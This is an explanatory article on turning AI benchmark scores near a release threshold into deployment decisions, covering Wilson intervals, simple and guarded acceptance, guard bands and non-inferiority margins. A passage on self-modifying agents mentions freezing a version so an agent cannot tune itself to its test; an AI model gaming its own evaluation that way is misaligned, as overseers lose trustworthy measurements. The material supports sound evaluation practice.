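# Using evaluation results to decide whether to deploy an AI model when scores fall near the threshold

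## Turning a benchmark score into a release decision

A deployment gate is a rule for deciding whether to release an AI model based on its test results. The team responsible sets the rule before the tests run. Under the rule, the model is deployed, blocked, or labeled needs-human, which means a named person decides. Software companies have long used similar checkpoints before shipping code. These checkpoints are harder to design for language models because the same input can produce different outputs.

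Most test results are easy to act on. If a model must answer 90% of questions correctly and answers only 60%, it clearly fails, and no statistical analysis is needed. The decision is harder when the score is close to the threshold. If the model answers 184 of 200 questions correctly, or 92%, it exceeds the requirement by four questions, and it isn't obvious whether that margin is enough to justify a release.

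### An ordinary gate and a frontier gate

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a chat assistant that does marketing analysis. Whenever engineers merge a change, the new version runs through a set of test scenarios, which grew from 59 to 133 during the study. The version goes ahead if it completes at least 80% of its tasks, retains context in at least 90% of long research conversations, handles at least 95% of the safety tests properly, cites sources in at least 80% of the answers that need them, and delivers 95% of its replies within 15 seconds. The gate rejects a version if any result falls below 70% of its target (56% for citations, for example). If a version misses a target by less than that, the release is put on hold until the engineers have reviewed it. Over 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases, the gate rejected two versions.

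All five of those conditions are required, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing one. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a release gate of this kind for software that helps investigators detect fraud and money laundering. There, a revised prompt needs a new release decision, just as a new model does. LLM judges, which are language models that score another model's answers, do part of the grading.

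A frontier developer faces a different decision when preparing to release a large general-purpose model that may also be good at breaking into computer networks. The developer might decide in advance not to release the model if it can complete 20% or more of a set of realistic break-in tasks without human help (the figure is only for illustration). Here, a low score is reassuring. A mistake is also harder to undo. The marketing firm can go back to last week's version, but a rollback won't repair the damage if an attacker has already used the model to break into a hospital's network.

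The threshold is the value that a gate compares a result with. Accuracy usually has a minimum requirement, which a model meets when the true value is at or above the threshold. A harm rate or a dangerous capability has a maximum limit, which a model meets when the true value is below the threshold. Engineers who test physical products have worked with both for decades. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body that harmonises rules for measuring instruments, gives the example of industrial waste water that may contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre.

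These definitions refer to the true value, which nobody can observe directly, so the decision has to rest on the measured value and can be wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts a model that does not meet the criterion, and a false block rejects one that does. The OIML guide calls the chances of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, respectively, because the customer suffers when a bad item is accepted and the manufacturer loses a good item when it is rejected. A false pass happens when chance raises the score under a minimum requirement or lowers it under a maximum limit. In the second case, a model that fails several break-in tasks by chance looks safer than it is.

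### Why the score is an estimate

Researchers have usually published benchmark scores as single numbers. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) consider this tolerable for informal comparisons between models, but not for deciding whether a model meets a required standard. They observe that people increasingly use evaluation results for such decisions.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed accounting for the uncertainty in a score by treating the test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that the test's makers could equally well have used. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the paper for a wider audience, calls this population the "question universe". The aim is to estimate the model's average score over the whole population. The test gives only the average over the questions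 drawn, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different figure.

If a model is correct on exactly 90% of the population of questions, it will get between 172 and 188 right on about 95% of separate 200-question tests drawn from that population. The same model could easily score 176 on one test and 184 on another.

Chance enters a second time when the model answers. Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, so a model may get a question right today and wrong tomorrow. Miller writes the score on question *i* as the sum of two parts,

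$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average score the model would get if it answered that question over and over, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular attempt. For a test of $n$ independent questions, the variance of the overall score (a measure of how far it tends to stray from the true average) splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

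The first term in the numerator comes from the choice of questions and the second from the randomness of the answers. At one extreme, a model always gets the same 92% of questions right and always fails the rest. All of its uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and repeating the test on the same 200 would give 184 every time. At the other extreme, a model has a 92% chance of getting each question right, so its score would vary between repetitions. A single run is not enough to distinguish the two models, but their total variance is the same, so an interval calculated from one run covers both sources of uncertainty, provided the questions are drawn independently.

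A model's benchmark score can change from one run to the next even when the set-up stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve set-ups of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, by running each one ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should in theory remove the randomness from the choice of words, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small differences. One model at temperature zero solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst run and 25.2% on its best, so if release had required 22%, the decision would have depended on which run the team used.

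Those agents solved roughly 16% to 64% of their tasks, which leaves more room for variation than a success rate of 92% does. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, shows less variation on more conventional benchmarks. The developers ran each model three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmarks tended to be small. One with 100 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, and one with 180 questions, close to the size of the running example, had 1.3.

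Before calculating an interval, a team has to decide which kind of accuracy it wants to estimate. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguished two kinds in a February 2026 publication, which its *New Report* summarises. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they also include the uncertainty from which questions were selected. A release decision nearly always needs generalised accuracy, because customers will ask questions beyond the 200 in the test.

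### The interval around 92%

A confidence interval is a range that a team computes from the data by a method that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For a proportion such as 184 out of 200, a good general choice is the interval that the American statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. It collects every true value that would make the observed score unsurprising. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes the construction as solving an equation for the true proportion $P$. In the simple case, the two ends of the interval are the solutions of

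$$\frac{(\hat p - P)^2}{P(1-P)/n} = z^2$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured proportion, $n$ the number of questions and $z$ a constant that sets the level of confidence, 1.96 for 95%. The solutions are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the running example, $\hat p$ is 0.92, $n$ is 200 and $z^2$ is 3.8416. The calculation goes as follows.

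- The first part of the numerator is 0.92 + 3.8416/400 = 0.9296.
- Under the square root stand 0.92 × 0.08/200 = 0.000368 and 3.8416/160,000 = 0.000024. Their sum is 0.000392, its root is 0.0198, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0388.
- The denominator is 1 + 3.8416/200 = 1.0192.
- Dividing gives 0.912 ± 0.038, or about 87.4% to 95.0%.

The ends of the interval are easy to check. A model with a true accuracy of 87.4% would get about 175 of 200 questions right on average, and 184 is 1.96 standard deviations above that. A model with a true accuracy of 95.0% would average 190, and 184 is 1.96 standard deviations below that.

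The score is above the 90% threshold, but the threshold is inside the interval, which makes this a straddling result. The data are consistent with a model that comfortably exceeds the requirement and with one that misses it by more than two points.

The textbook interval, which Miller also uses, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 88.2% to 95.8%, which still straddles the threshold. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that the share of samples in which this interval contains the true value is erratic, and that the usual advice about when it is safe to use is unreliable. The paper recommends Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval for small samples, and a close relative of Wilson's for larger ones. For 184 out of 200, that relative gives 87.3% to 95.1%, so the choice between the better methods hardly matters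 here. Choosing one of them over the textbook interval matters a great deal when the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model produces no harmful answers in 200 attempts, the textbook interval has zero width, as though the team had proved the model harmless, while Wilson's runs from zero to 1.9%.

The 95% describes the method. Across many tests of 200 fresh questions, each with its own interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies between 87.4% and 95.0%. It also doesn't predict where the next score will fall, because a second test would have its own random error.

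A team that wants the probability that a particular model meets the threshold also needs to state what it believed about the model before the test. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built this way, which an IT consulting firm uses to assess clients' systems that answer questions from stored documents. The default starting assumption is that every true pass rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and the test results then update it. Under that assumption, 184 correct answers out of 200 give a probability of about 80% that the true accuracy is at least 90%. This probability is useful, but it depends on the starting assumption and can't be read off the confidence interval. The "coverage interval" in the OIML guide can add to the confusion because it is a probability statement of this kind, not a confidence interval.

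### From the interval to a decision

A release decision involves three questions that reports often run together: what the model scored, how certain that score is, and what to do about it. In the running example, the model scored 92% on 200 questions. The interval from 87.4% to 95.0% covers only sampling uncertainty, not problems such as a biased LLM judge or an error in the harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools and time limits and does the scoring. The score and the interval don't settle whether to release the model.

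If a model scores 92% against a 90% threshold and the confidence interval includes 90%, the result is inconclusive at that confidence level. The test measured the criterion, but too imprecisely to show whether the model meets it. Reporting a pass would ignore the uncertainty in the score, and reporting a failure would treat a lack of proof that the model meets the threshold as proof that it doesn't.

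An inconclusive result also differs from a missing one, where no valid measurement of a required criterion exists. Zeloni and colleagues warn that averaging over the available data confuses a bad measurement with an absent one. Their gate is fail-closed, meaning that absent or invalid evidence can never produce a pass.

The OIML guide divides a conformity test into three successive steps: measuring, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do next. The last two steps follow what it calls a decision rule, which documents how the tester will allow for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The guide offers methods for calculating the risks, but it treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. A team can use statistics to work out how often a given rule will let a bad model through,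 but the team or its regulator has to decide how often is acceptable.

There are four main views on what the rule should be when the threshold falls inside the interval. Under simple acceptance, a model passes if its measured score meets the threshold, so 92% is enough. Under guarded acceptance, the score must clear the threshold by a margin that covers the uncertainty, so a model whose interval reaches down to 87.4% does not pass. A third view is that the decision should be whichever action has the lower expected harm, given the harm that a false pass and a false block would each do. The fourth view, which is specific to dangerous capabilities, is that a developer should treat a danger threshold as crossed unless the evidence can rule that out.

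## Deciding by the measured score alone

Under simple acceptance, a team decides by the measured score alone. Most teams apply this rule without naming it. If a model must answer at least 90% of 200 questions correctly, it passes with 180 correct answers and is blocked with 179.

Anyone can check a decision based on the score alone by comparing the score with the threshold, and the rule needs only one run of one test. It also always gives an answer, which matters to a team that ships a new version every week and can't call a meeting over each close result.

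Deciding by the measured score alone also has a statistical justification, because a model that scores above the threshold is usually more likely than not to meet the requirement. JCGM (2012), the joint committee that wrote the measurement guide OIML publishes, derives this for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve, when the tester knew little about the item beforehand. For a model with 184 correct answers out of 200, the probability of meeting the requirement was about 80%, assuming every true accuracy was equally likely beforehand. A team that considers a false pass and a false block equally bad has no reason to block a model that probably meets the requirement.

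A team that considers false passes worse than false failures can build a safety margin into the threshold. If its customers need 88% accuracy, it can require 90% and still decide by comparing the measured score with the threshold. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, gives examples from other fields. Some product standards already allow for typical measurement uncertainty in their limits. The World Anti-Doping Agency adds a fixed margin to its limits, based on the largest uncertainty it accepts from a laboratory, so every laboratory uses the same limit.

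### Shared risk in product testing

Testing laboratories also call simple acceptance "shared risk". As JCGM describes it, the producer and the user agree to accept any item whose measured value is within the limit, and they share the consequences of wrong decisions. When the measured value is at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50% whether the item is accepted or rejected.

Both sides usually make this agreement only after judging the measurement uncertainty small enough for the purpose. One way to do this is to cap the uncertainty. In JCGM's example from the legal inspection of measuring instruments, the uncertainty of the inspector's check (roughly half the width of a 95% interval) may be at most a third of the error the instrument is allowed. If a scale is allowed an error of 30 grams, the uncertainty of the check may be at most 10 grams.

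The Vietnamese arm of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, uses simple acceptance by default. Under the company's *Decision Rule* (2022), the laboratory does not account for or report measurement uncertainty unless the test standard or the customer requires it. The company tells customers that the risk of a wrong decision can reach 50% near the limit.

TÜV Rheinland bases its rule partly on IEC Guide 115, a guide for electrical testing. Under one procedure in that guide, a laboratory controls its instruments, room conditions, methods and staff training so tightly that it can treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible. AI evaluators can't easily do the same, because even if they fix the prompts, the harness and the model version, the sampling of 200 questions by itself leaves an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way.

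The idea of sharing the risk also applies only in part. A company that buys a chat assistant can agree to the rule in its contract, but a hospital that an attacker might target using a frontier model has no such contract with the developer.

### How often the rule is wrong

The error rates are easy to calculate if the questions are independent and the model has the same chance of answering each one correctly. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a weighted coin. For a model with true accuracy $p$ and a test of 200 questions, the chance of a pass is

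$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=180}^{200} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k}$$

This sums the probabilities of every score from 180 to 200. The table gives the results for three true accuracies and three test sizes, all with a 90% threshold.

| Questions | Correct answers needed | Model at 88% passes | Model at exactly 90% passes | Model at 92% is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 43.5% | 61.6% | 20.8% |
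| 200 | 180 | 22.7% | 55.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2.7% | 52.7% | 1.0% |

On the 200-question test, a model whose true accuracy is two points below the requirement has nearly a one in four chance of release. A model at exactly 90% meets the requirement but is falsely blocked 44% of the time, while a model at 89.9% does not meet it but passes slightly more than half the time.

A model that is two points too weak passes more often than a model two points better than required fails, partly because a score of exactly 180 counts as a pass. This difference shrinks as the test gets longer.

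Lengthening the test from 50 questions to 1,000 cuts the 88% model's chance of passing from 43.5% to 2.7%. It hardly helps with a model right at the threshold, which will pass about half the time however many questions the team asks.

As the same figures show, a margin built into the threshold gives dependable protection only if the team also fixes the size of the test. Suppose customers need 88% and the team requires 90% to be safe. A model just short of 88% would pass about 3% of the time on a 1,000-question test, which many teams would accept, but more than 40% of the time on a 50-question test. The anti-doping margin works across laboratories because the agency also limits their uncertainty.

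### Three outcomes without an interval

Some gates have a middle outcome and still decide by the measured score alone. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes one for agents that work in banking, insurance and healthcare. The gate is part of FAOS, a platform made by a company that Tuan founded. It approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios and rejects one that passes fewer than 80%. An agent that scores in between needs approval from an authorised person.

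The middle band depends only on how high the score is and doesn't account for uncertainty. An agent that passes 92% of 20,000 scenarios goes to a person for review even though there is very little uncertainty in its score. An agent that passes 29 out of 30 scores 96.7% and gets automatic approval, although its Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 99%.

Tuan and Sanyal generated 30 scenarios for each test suite in their experiment. With 30 scenarios, an agent whose true pass rate is only 90% would receive automatic approval about 18% of the time. With 200 scenarios, that figure falls below 1%. The proposed certificate includes the scenarios and their results, which are enough to calculate an interval, but the verdict doesn't use one. Maiorano's gate for the marketing assistant has the same weakness because its review band is also a fixed range of scores.

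FAOS offers no evidence yet on how well these cut-offs work, because the experiment compared ways of writing test scenarios and the gate is a proposed design. Tuan and Sanyal call the 95% and 80% figures illustrative and say they have not calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in their pilot reached 95%.

Point estimates also appear in writing on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary organisation that sets a risk limit of 0.25. Testing and field data give its new system a risk score of 0.18. Because this is below the limit, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment. The example includes no interval for the score.

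Whether a score of 0.18 is comfortably below the 0.25 limit depends on how much data it is based on. If the score were the share of trials that ended badly, 18 bad outcomes in 100 trials would give a Wilson interval of 11.7% to 26.7%, which includes the limit. With 36 in 200, the interval would be 13.3% to 23.9%, entirely below the limit. A composite risk score would be harder to judge, because its uncertainty also depends on how the organisation weighted its parts.

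This example leaves out uncertainty, but Lee and colleagues account for it elsewhere in the paper, so it would be a mistake to cite the example as support for ignoring uncertainty. They use the example to illustrate statistical reasoning, and just before it they list estimating confidence bounds as one use of such reasoning. In one of their model arguments, the risk rate must be within its threshold "within statistical confidence interval", and in another, the developer should carry uncertainty through when combining several measures.

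### Is it a valid decision rule?

UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, argues in Appendix D of *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (LAB 48, 2024) that simple acceptance with no condition attached is not a valid decision rule. The argument starts from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which requires a decision rule that takes account of measurement uncertainty. UKAS rejects the reply that a laboratory can account for uncertainty by ignoring it if the customer wants, comparing this to obeying a red light by not obeying it.

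A more serious defence of simple acceptance is that the customer has accepted the risk. UKAS answers with an example in which an item conforms if its true value is between −1 and 1, and the measured value is 0.5. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. If it is 2, the probability of conforming is 37%, and if it is 10, 8%. Simple acceptance passes the item in all three cases, so a customer who agrees to the rule without any limit on the uncertainty can't know which of these risks they have accepted. In UKAS's view, reporting the uncertainty afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty played no part in the decision.

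A benchmark requirement of 90% with no minimum test size would let a team pass a model that answered nine out of ten questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would get at least nine right about 66% of the time. The requirement therefore has no definite error rate unless it specifies the number of questions.

Defenders of simple acceptance can point to ILAC, which includes it among its standard options. (ILAC's guidelines now have a technically equivalent replacement from another body, Global ACI, according to UKAS's *2026.06 Publications update* (2026).) ILAC holds that the people who receive a test result take the risk because they choose the decision rule. It also notes that a guard band, a margin between the limit and the value needed to pass, lowers the risk of a false pass only by raising the risk of a false block. False blocks can be expensive. When a laboratory fails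 a company's measuring instrument, the company may have to investigate, and even recall, products it checked with that instrument.

ILAC also distinguishes the risk for a single item from the average risk across many. If few items are close to the limit, simple acceptance will rarely go wrong overall. Suppose nine in ten of a team's candidate models have a true accuracy of 97% and the rest have 88%. Each bad model has a 22.7% chance of passing the 200-question test, but only about 2.5% of the models that pass would be bad. This is a good argument for simple acceptance when a team has a long record of similar releases. The argument is much weaker for a new kind of model, where nobody knows how many candidates fall short, or for a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it just reaches the target.

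The two sides disagree less than they seem to. ILAC's worked example of simple acceptance requires the uncertainty to be less than a third of the tolerance. UKAS accepts the rule with a similar condition, and suggests that laboratories ask customers how much uncertainty would be too much. In one of its examples, a vehicle passes if it weighs less than 2,200 kg and the uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. Another has three outcomes, and the tester must repeat the measurement if the uncertainty is too large. UKAS rejects a rule that neither states a limit on uncertainty nor relies on a controlled test method that limits it. TÜV Rheinland's reliance on IEC Guide 115 might satisfy UKAS, but it would want to see how the method controls the uncertainty, not just a statement that it does.

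An AI team could adopt the same condition by allowing a pass only when the 95% interval extends no more than two points either side of its centre. For scores near 90%, this takes roughly 870 questions. The running example has an interval of 3.8 points either way, so it would not qualify, and the team would have to test further or refer the case to a person. A 1,000-question test would qualify, and a model with a true score of 88% would pass it only 2.7% of the time.

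The cap on uncertainty does not reduce the risk at the threshold. In ILAC's own example, the risk that an accepted item is outside the limit can be as high as 50% even when the uncertainty is within the cap. A model with a true score of 89.9% would still pass the 1,000-question test about half the time, and a team that finds this unacceptable has to require a measured score above 90%.

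## Passing only when the whole interval clears the threshold

Under guarded acceptance, a score above the threshold isn't enough. The whole confidence interval has to be on the right side of it. For a minimum requirement, such as 90% accuracy, there are three outcomes:

- The model passes if the lower end of the interval is at or above the threshold.
- The gate blocks it if the upper end is below the threshold.
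- Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

When the threshold is a maximum, such as a cap on the harm rate, the directions reverse. The model passes if the upper end of the interval is below the threshold, and the gate blocks it if the lower end is at or above the threshold. Otherwise, the result is again inconclusive.

An inconclusive result doesn't settle whether to deploy the model, so the team also has to decide in advance what to do if it gets one. The team might keep the model out of production until a named person has considered the case, or until it has run more tests.

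In the running example, there is no need to work out an interval for every possible score. Wilson's interval excludes the threshold only when the score is more than 1.96 standard deviations away from it, calculated as if the true accuracy were exactly 90%:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200}} = 0.0416$$

To pass, the model therefore has to score at least about 4.2 points above 90%, and the gate blocks it if it scores at least that far below. A pass requires 189 or more correct answers and a block requires 171 or fewer, so the model with 184 has an inconclusive result. If a frontier developer sets a 20% limit on 200 independent break-in tasks, the model would pass if it completed 28 or fewer, and the gate would block it if it completed 52 or more.

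### Why a straddling result is not a pass

A model with a true accuracy of 89% doesn't meet the requirement, but it would score 184 or higher on about one test in ten.

If a team passes every model that the test doesn't prove inadequate, it can make release easier by testing less, because a poor test is less likely to show a shortfall. With 20 questions, for example, Wilson's interval is wholly below the 90% threshold only at 15 correct answers or fewer, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% would pass about 63% of the time.

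Guarded acceptance removes that incentive because a model passes only if the evidence shows that it meets the requirement. No model can pass a 20-question test, since even a perfect score has an interval that starts at about 84%. The test needs at least 35 questions, and with exactly 35 the model must answer all of them correctly.

The three-outcome rule also avoids rejecting a model just because it scores slightly below the threshold. Simple acceptance blocks a model with 176 correct answers, although its true accuracy could easily be above 90%. Under the three-outcome rule, this result is inconclusive too.

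The table gives the exact binomial probabilities for 200 independent questions and a 90% threshold, with simple acceptance for comparison.

| True accuracy | Passes (189 or more) | Inconclusive (172 to 188) | Blocked (171 or fewer) | Passes under simple acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.2% | 83.5% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 95.6% | 2.7% | 55.9% |
| 92% | 11.7% | 88.2% | 0.1% | 87.8% |
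| 95% | 70.0% | 30.0% | under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 97% | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A model at 88% now passes about once in 650 tests, and a model at 89.9% passes less than 2% of the time. But a model at 92%, which meets the requirement, passes only about 12% of the time.

### Guard bands

Engineers who test physical products get the same protection from a guard band. OIML distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. In the running example, these limits are 90% and about 94.2%, so the guard band between them is about 4.2 points wide.

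Laboratories usually set the width as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty $U$, which is twice the standard uncertainty $u$ and so roughly half the width of a 95% interval. If the errors follow a bell curve and the tester knew little about the item beforehand, an item measured exactly at the acceptance limit has a probability of

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{w}{u}\right)$$

of not conforming, where $w$ is the width of the guard band and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no guard band this is 50%. With a band of $2u$ it is 2.3%, and it is lower for any item measured further inside the limit.

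ILAC lists several common widths with the risk each allows. The last column below applies them to the running example, where $u$ is 2.12 points at the threshold.

| Guard band | Highest risk that an accepted item does not conform | Correct answers needed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 180 |
| 0.83 *U* | 5% | 188 |
| *U* | 2.5% | 189 |
| 1.5 *U* | 0.16% | 193 |
| 3 *U* | 1 in a million | impossible |

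The widest band would put the acceptance limit above 100%, so 200 questions can't give a team that much assurance, however good the model is.

A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, where it protects the party being tested. OIML calls this guarded rejection and gives the example of speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. The three-outcome rule uses both kinds of band, so the team needs clear evidence either to deploy a model or to declare that it has failed.

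A laboratory can also use a guard band with only two outcomes, where any score below the acceptance limit fails. The model with 184 correct answers would then fail and be recorded the same way as a model with 120.

ILAC also describes a version with four outcomes. A result beyond the guard band is a pass or a fail, as before. A result inside the band is a "conditional pass" if the measured value meets the limit and a "conditional fail" if it doesn't. The running example, with 184 correct answers, would be a conditional pass, and a model with 176 would be a conditional fail.

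These labels preserve some information, since a model with a conditional pass is more likely to meet the threshold than one with a conditional fail. But the wording is risky in a release process because a busy manager may notice only the word "pass". ILAC puts the chance of a wrong acceptance at up to 50% for a conditional pass close to the limit, the same as under simple acceptance. It would be safer to record both results as inconclusive and state the score next to the verdict.

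### How wide the margin should be

People have disagreed about how wide a guard band should be, even in fields that have long used them. ISO 14253-1 is the international standard for deciding whether manufactured parts have the right dimensions. In 2012, OIML described its default as a guard band of one full expanded uncertainty, with a maximum risk of 2.3%.

*Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* (Shakarji and Phillips, 2015) describes a proposal to base the band on the 95th percentile of the measurement errors instead, which in most cases would shrink it to about 82.5% of the expanded uncertainty. Shakarji and Phillips expected such changes to have important consequences for people who work in measurement. The proposal appears to have been adopted, because ILAC's list gives the 2017 edition of the standard a band of 0.83 *U* and a risk of up to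 5%.

The new default roughly doubles the risk of a false pass, but manufacturers lose fewer good parts. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) treats such a choice as a business decision, as does OIML.

Shakarji and Phillips also mention a proposed American rule that would combine guard bands with simple acceptance. Simple acceptance would apply when the uncertainty is no more than a quarter of the tolerance. A less precise measurement could still support a decision if the result was far enough from the limit to keep the risk equally low.

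AI teams face the same choice between 2.5% and 5% when they choose between a two-sided interval and a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the error at each end. When the threshold is a minimum, only error at the lower end can cause a false pass, so the nominal risk of a false pass is 2.5%. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% at the lower end, which raises that risk to 5%.

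With a one-sided bound from the exact binomial method, the pass mark in the running example falls from 189 to 188, and a model with a true accuracy of 92% passes about 18% of the time instead of 12%. Wilson's approximation would lower the pass mark to 187, but a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would then pass 5.7% of the time, slightly above the stated 5%. The result of 184 correct answers remains inconclusive under all of these methods.

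Either bound is defensible, but the team has to specify which one it will use before the test. If the rule specifies only "95% confidence" and the model scores 188, someone can pick the bound that gives the verdict they want. ILAC expects laboratories and customers to agree on the decision rule before the measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another.

A team also risks applying the margin twice. ILAC considers a further guard band unnecessary when a published limit already includes one. If customers need only 88% accuracy and the team chose 90% as a precaution, it should compare the interval with 88%. The pass mark is then 186, and the running example still misses it, by two questions instead of five.

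### A limit on errors

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) applied the three-outcome rule to a maximum limit. When engineers set up a machine, they have to tell its controller what each sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. A reversed sign can make the machine unstable. In İşcan's system, a small language model proposes some of these settings from a written requirement, and a separate program without a language model decides whether to release them.

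İşcan set the criterion before the test tasks existed: no more than 5% of the released settings was allowed to be wrong. The verdict would be "supported" if a one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate was at most 5%, "refuted" if the corresponding lower bound was above 5%, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Under this rule, even a system that makes no errors needs a minimum number of releases to pass. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 correct releases in a row would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. For 58 releases it would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. İşcan therefore specified in advance that the system would need at least 59 releases without an error.

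The system released settings for 83 of the 144 tasks, and none were wrong. The upper bound was 3.54%, so the verdict was "supported". İşcan had also guarded against a result that depended on a few easy machines. If there were no errors, the releases had to come from at least two-thirds of the 24 machines, and no machine could supply more than a fifth of the releases. Otherwise, the verdict would have been "inconclusive".

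İşcan later recorded one wrong release among 146 outside the benchmark. This is compatible with an error rate below 5%, but it shows that passing a maximum limit doesn't mean the rate is zero. The bound also depends on the 83 releases being independent, and İşcan acknowledges that they weren't, since several came from the same machine.

### No worse than the current version

Teams often compare an update with the model already in use rather than with a fixed score. An update that changes nothing important should pass, but if the two versions are equally good, the interval for the difference between them will usually include zero. A rule requiring the whole interval to be above zero would hold back almost every harmless update.

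The usual solution is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the team will tolerate. The update passes if the lower end of the interval for the difference is no further below zero than the margin.

Suppose the current version answers 185 of the 200 questions correctly and the update answers 184. The update correctly answers seven questions that the current version missed, but misses eight that the current version answered correctly. The difference is −0.5 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −4.3 to +3.3. The update passes with a margin of five points, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of two, because a loss of more than two points is still plausible.

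Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, uses such margins to gate changes by agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. An agent can keep a change only if the changed version shows a meaningful improvement on at least one main objective and non-inferiority on every protected capability. The team freezes the new version before testing it on fresh data, so the agent can't tune itself to the test.

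The choice of comparison matters over a series of updates. If a team compares each version only with the one before and tolerates a loss of two points, ten updates could each lose nearly two points and all meet the criterion. The model would end up almost 20 points worse. Lonkar therefore compares the protected capabilities with a fixed reference version. A team can replace the reference, but only after testing the new one against the old one with a tolerance of its own. If the margin is $\epsilon$ and the tolerances for successive replacements are $\rho_0, \rho_1, \ldots, \rho_{K-1}$, the total loss since the first reference can be at most

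$$\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k$$

provided all the confidence bounds hold. With a margin of two points and three replacements at one point each, the limit is five points.

Lonkar also separates rejected updates from inconclusive ones. An update is rejected when it breaks a fixed constraint or the data establish that it misses a requirement. It is inconclusive when the lower bound is too low to pass but the data don't establish a real loss. The current version stays in place in both cases, but Lonkar wants the logs to distinguish them, because an engineer should probably abandon or repair a rejected update, while an inconclusive one may only need a larger test. The paper's pseudocode has a single "reject" branch for both, so a team that copied it would lose the distinction.

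### An undecided verdict on medical rules

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows what happens when a real result falls near the threshold. Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote 142 questions about the country's clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises, what doctors may bill for and who can get a funded vaccine. He tested 28 models between July and October 2026. A program marked each answer by exact comparison with an answer key, without an LLM judge.

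Epstein wrote the decision rule on 10 July, before running any model. It applied to the leading model's accuracy when given the question without the text of the relevant clinical rule. If the whole Wilson interval was below the threshold, the verdict would be that models measurably fail. If the whole interval was above it, the verdict would be that they clear the threshold. If the interval crossed the threshold, Epstein would add questions before declaring a result. The rule has the same form as a deployment gate, although its verdict was to decide whether his project continued.

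The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, correctly answered 127 of the 137 questions that counted towards this score. Its accuracy was 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%.

On 7 September, after seeing results from an earlier version of the benchmark, Epstein raised the threshold from its original 90% to 95%. He argued on clinical grounds that one error in ten is too many when an answer decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He also disclosed that the change made a "models fail" verdict easier to reach, and that reaching that verdict would have meant continuing the project.

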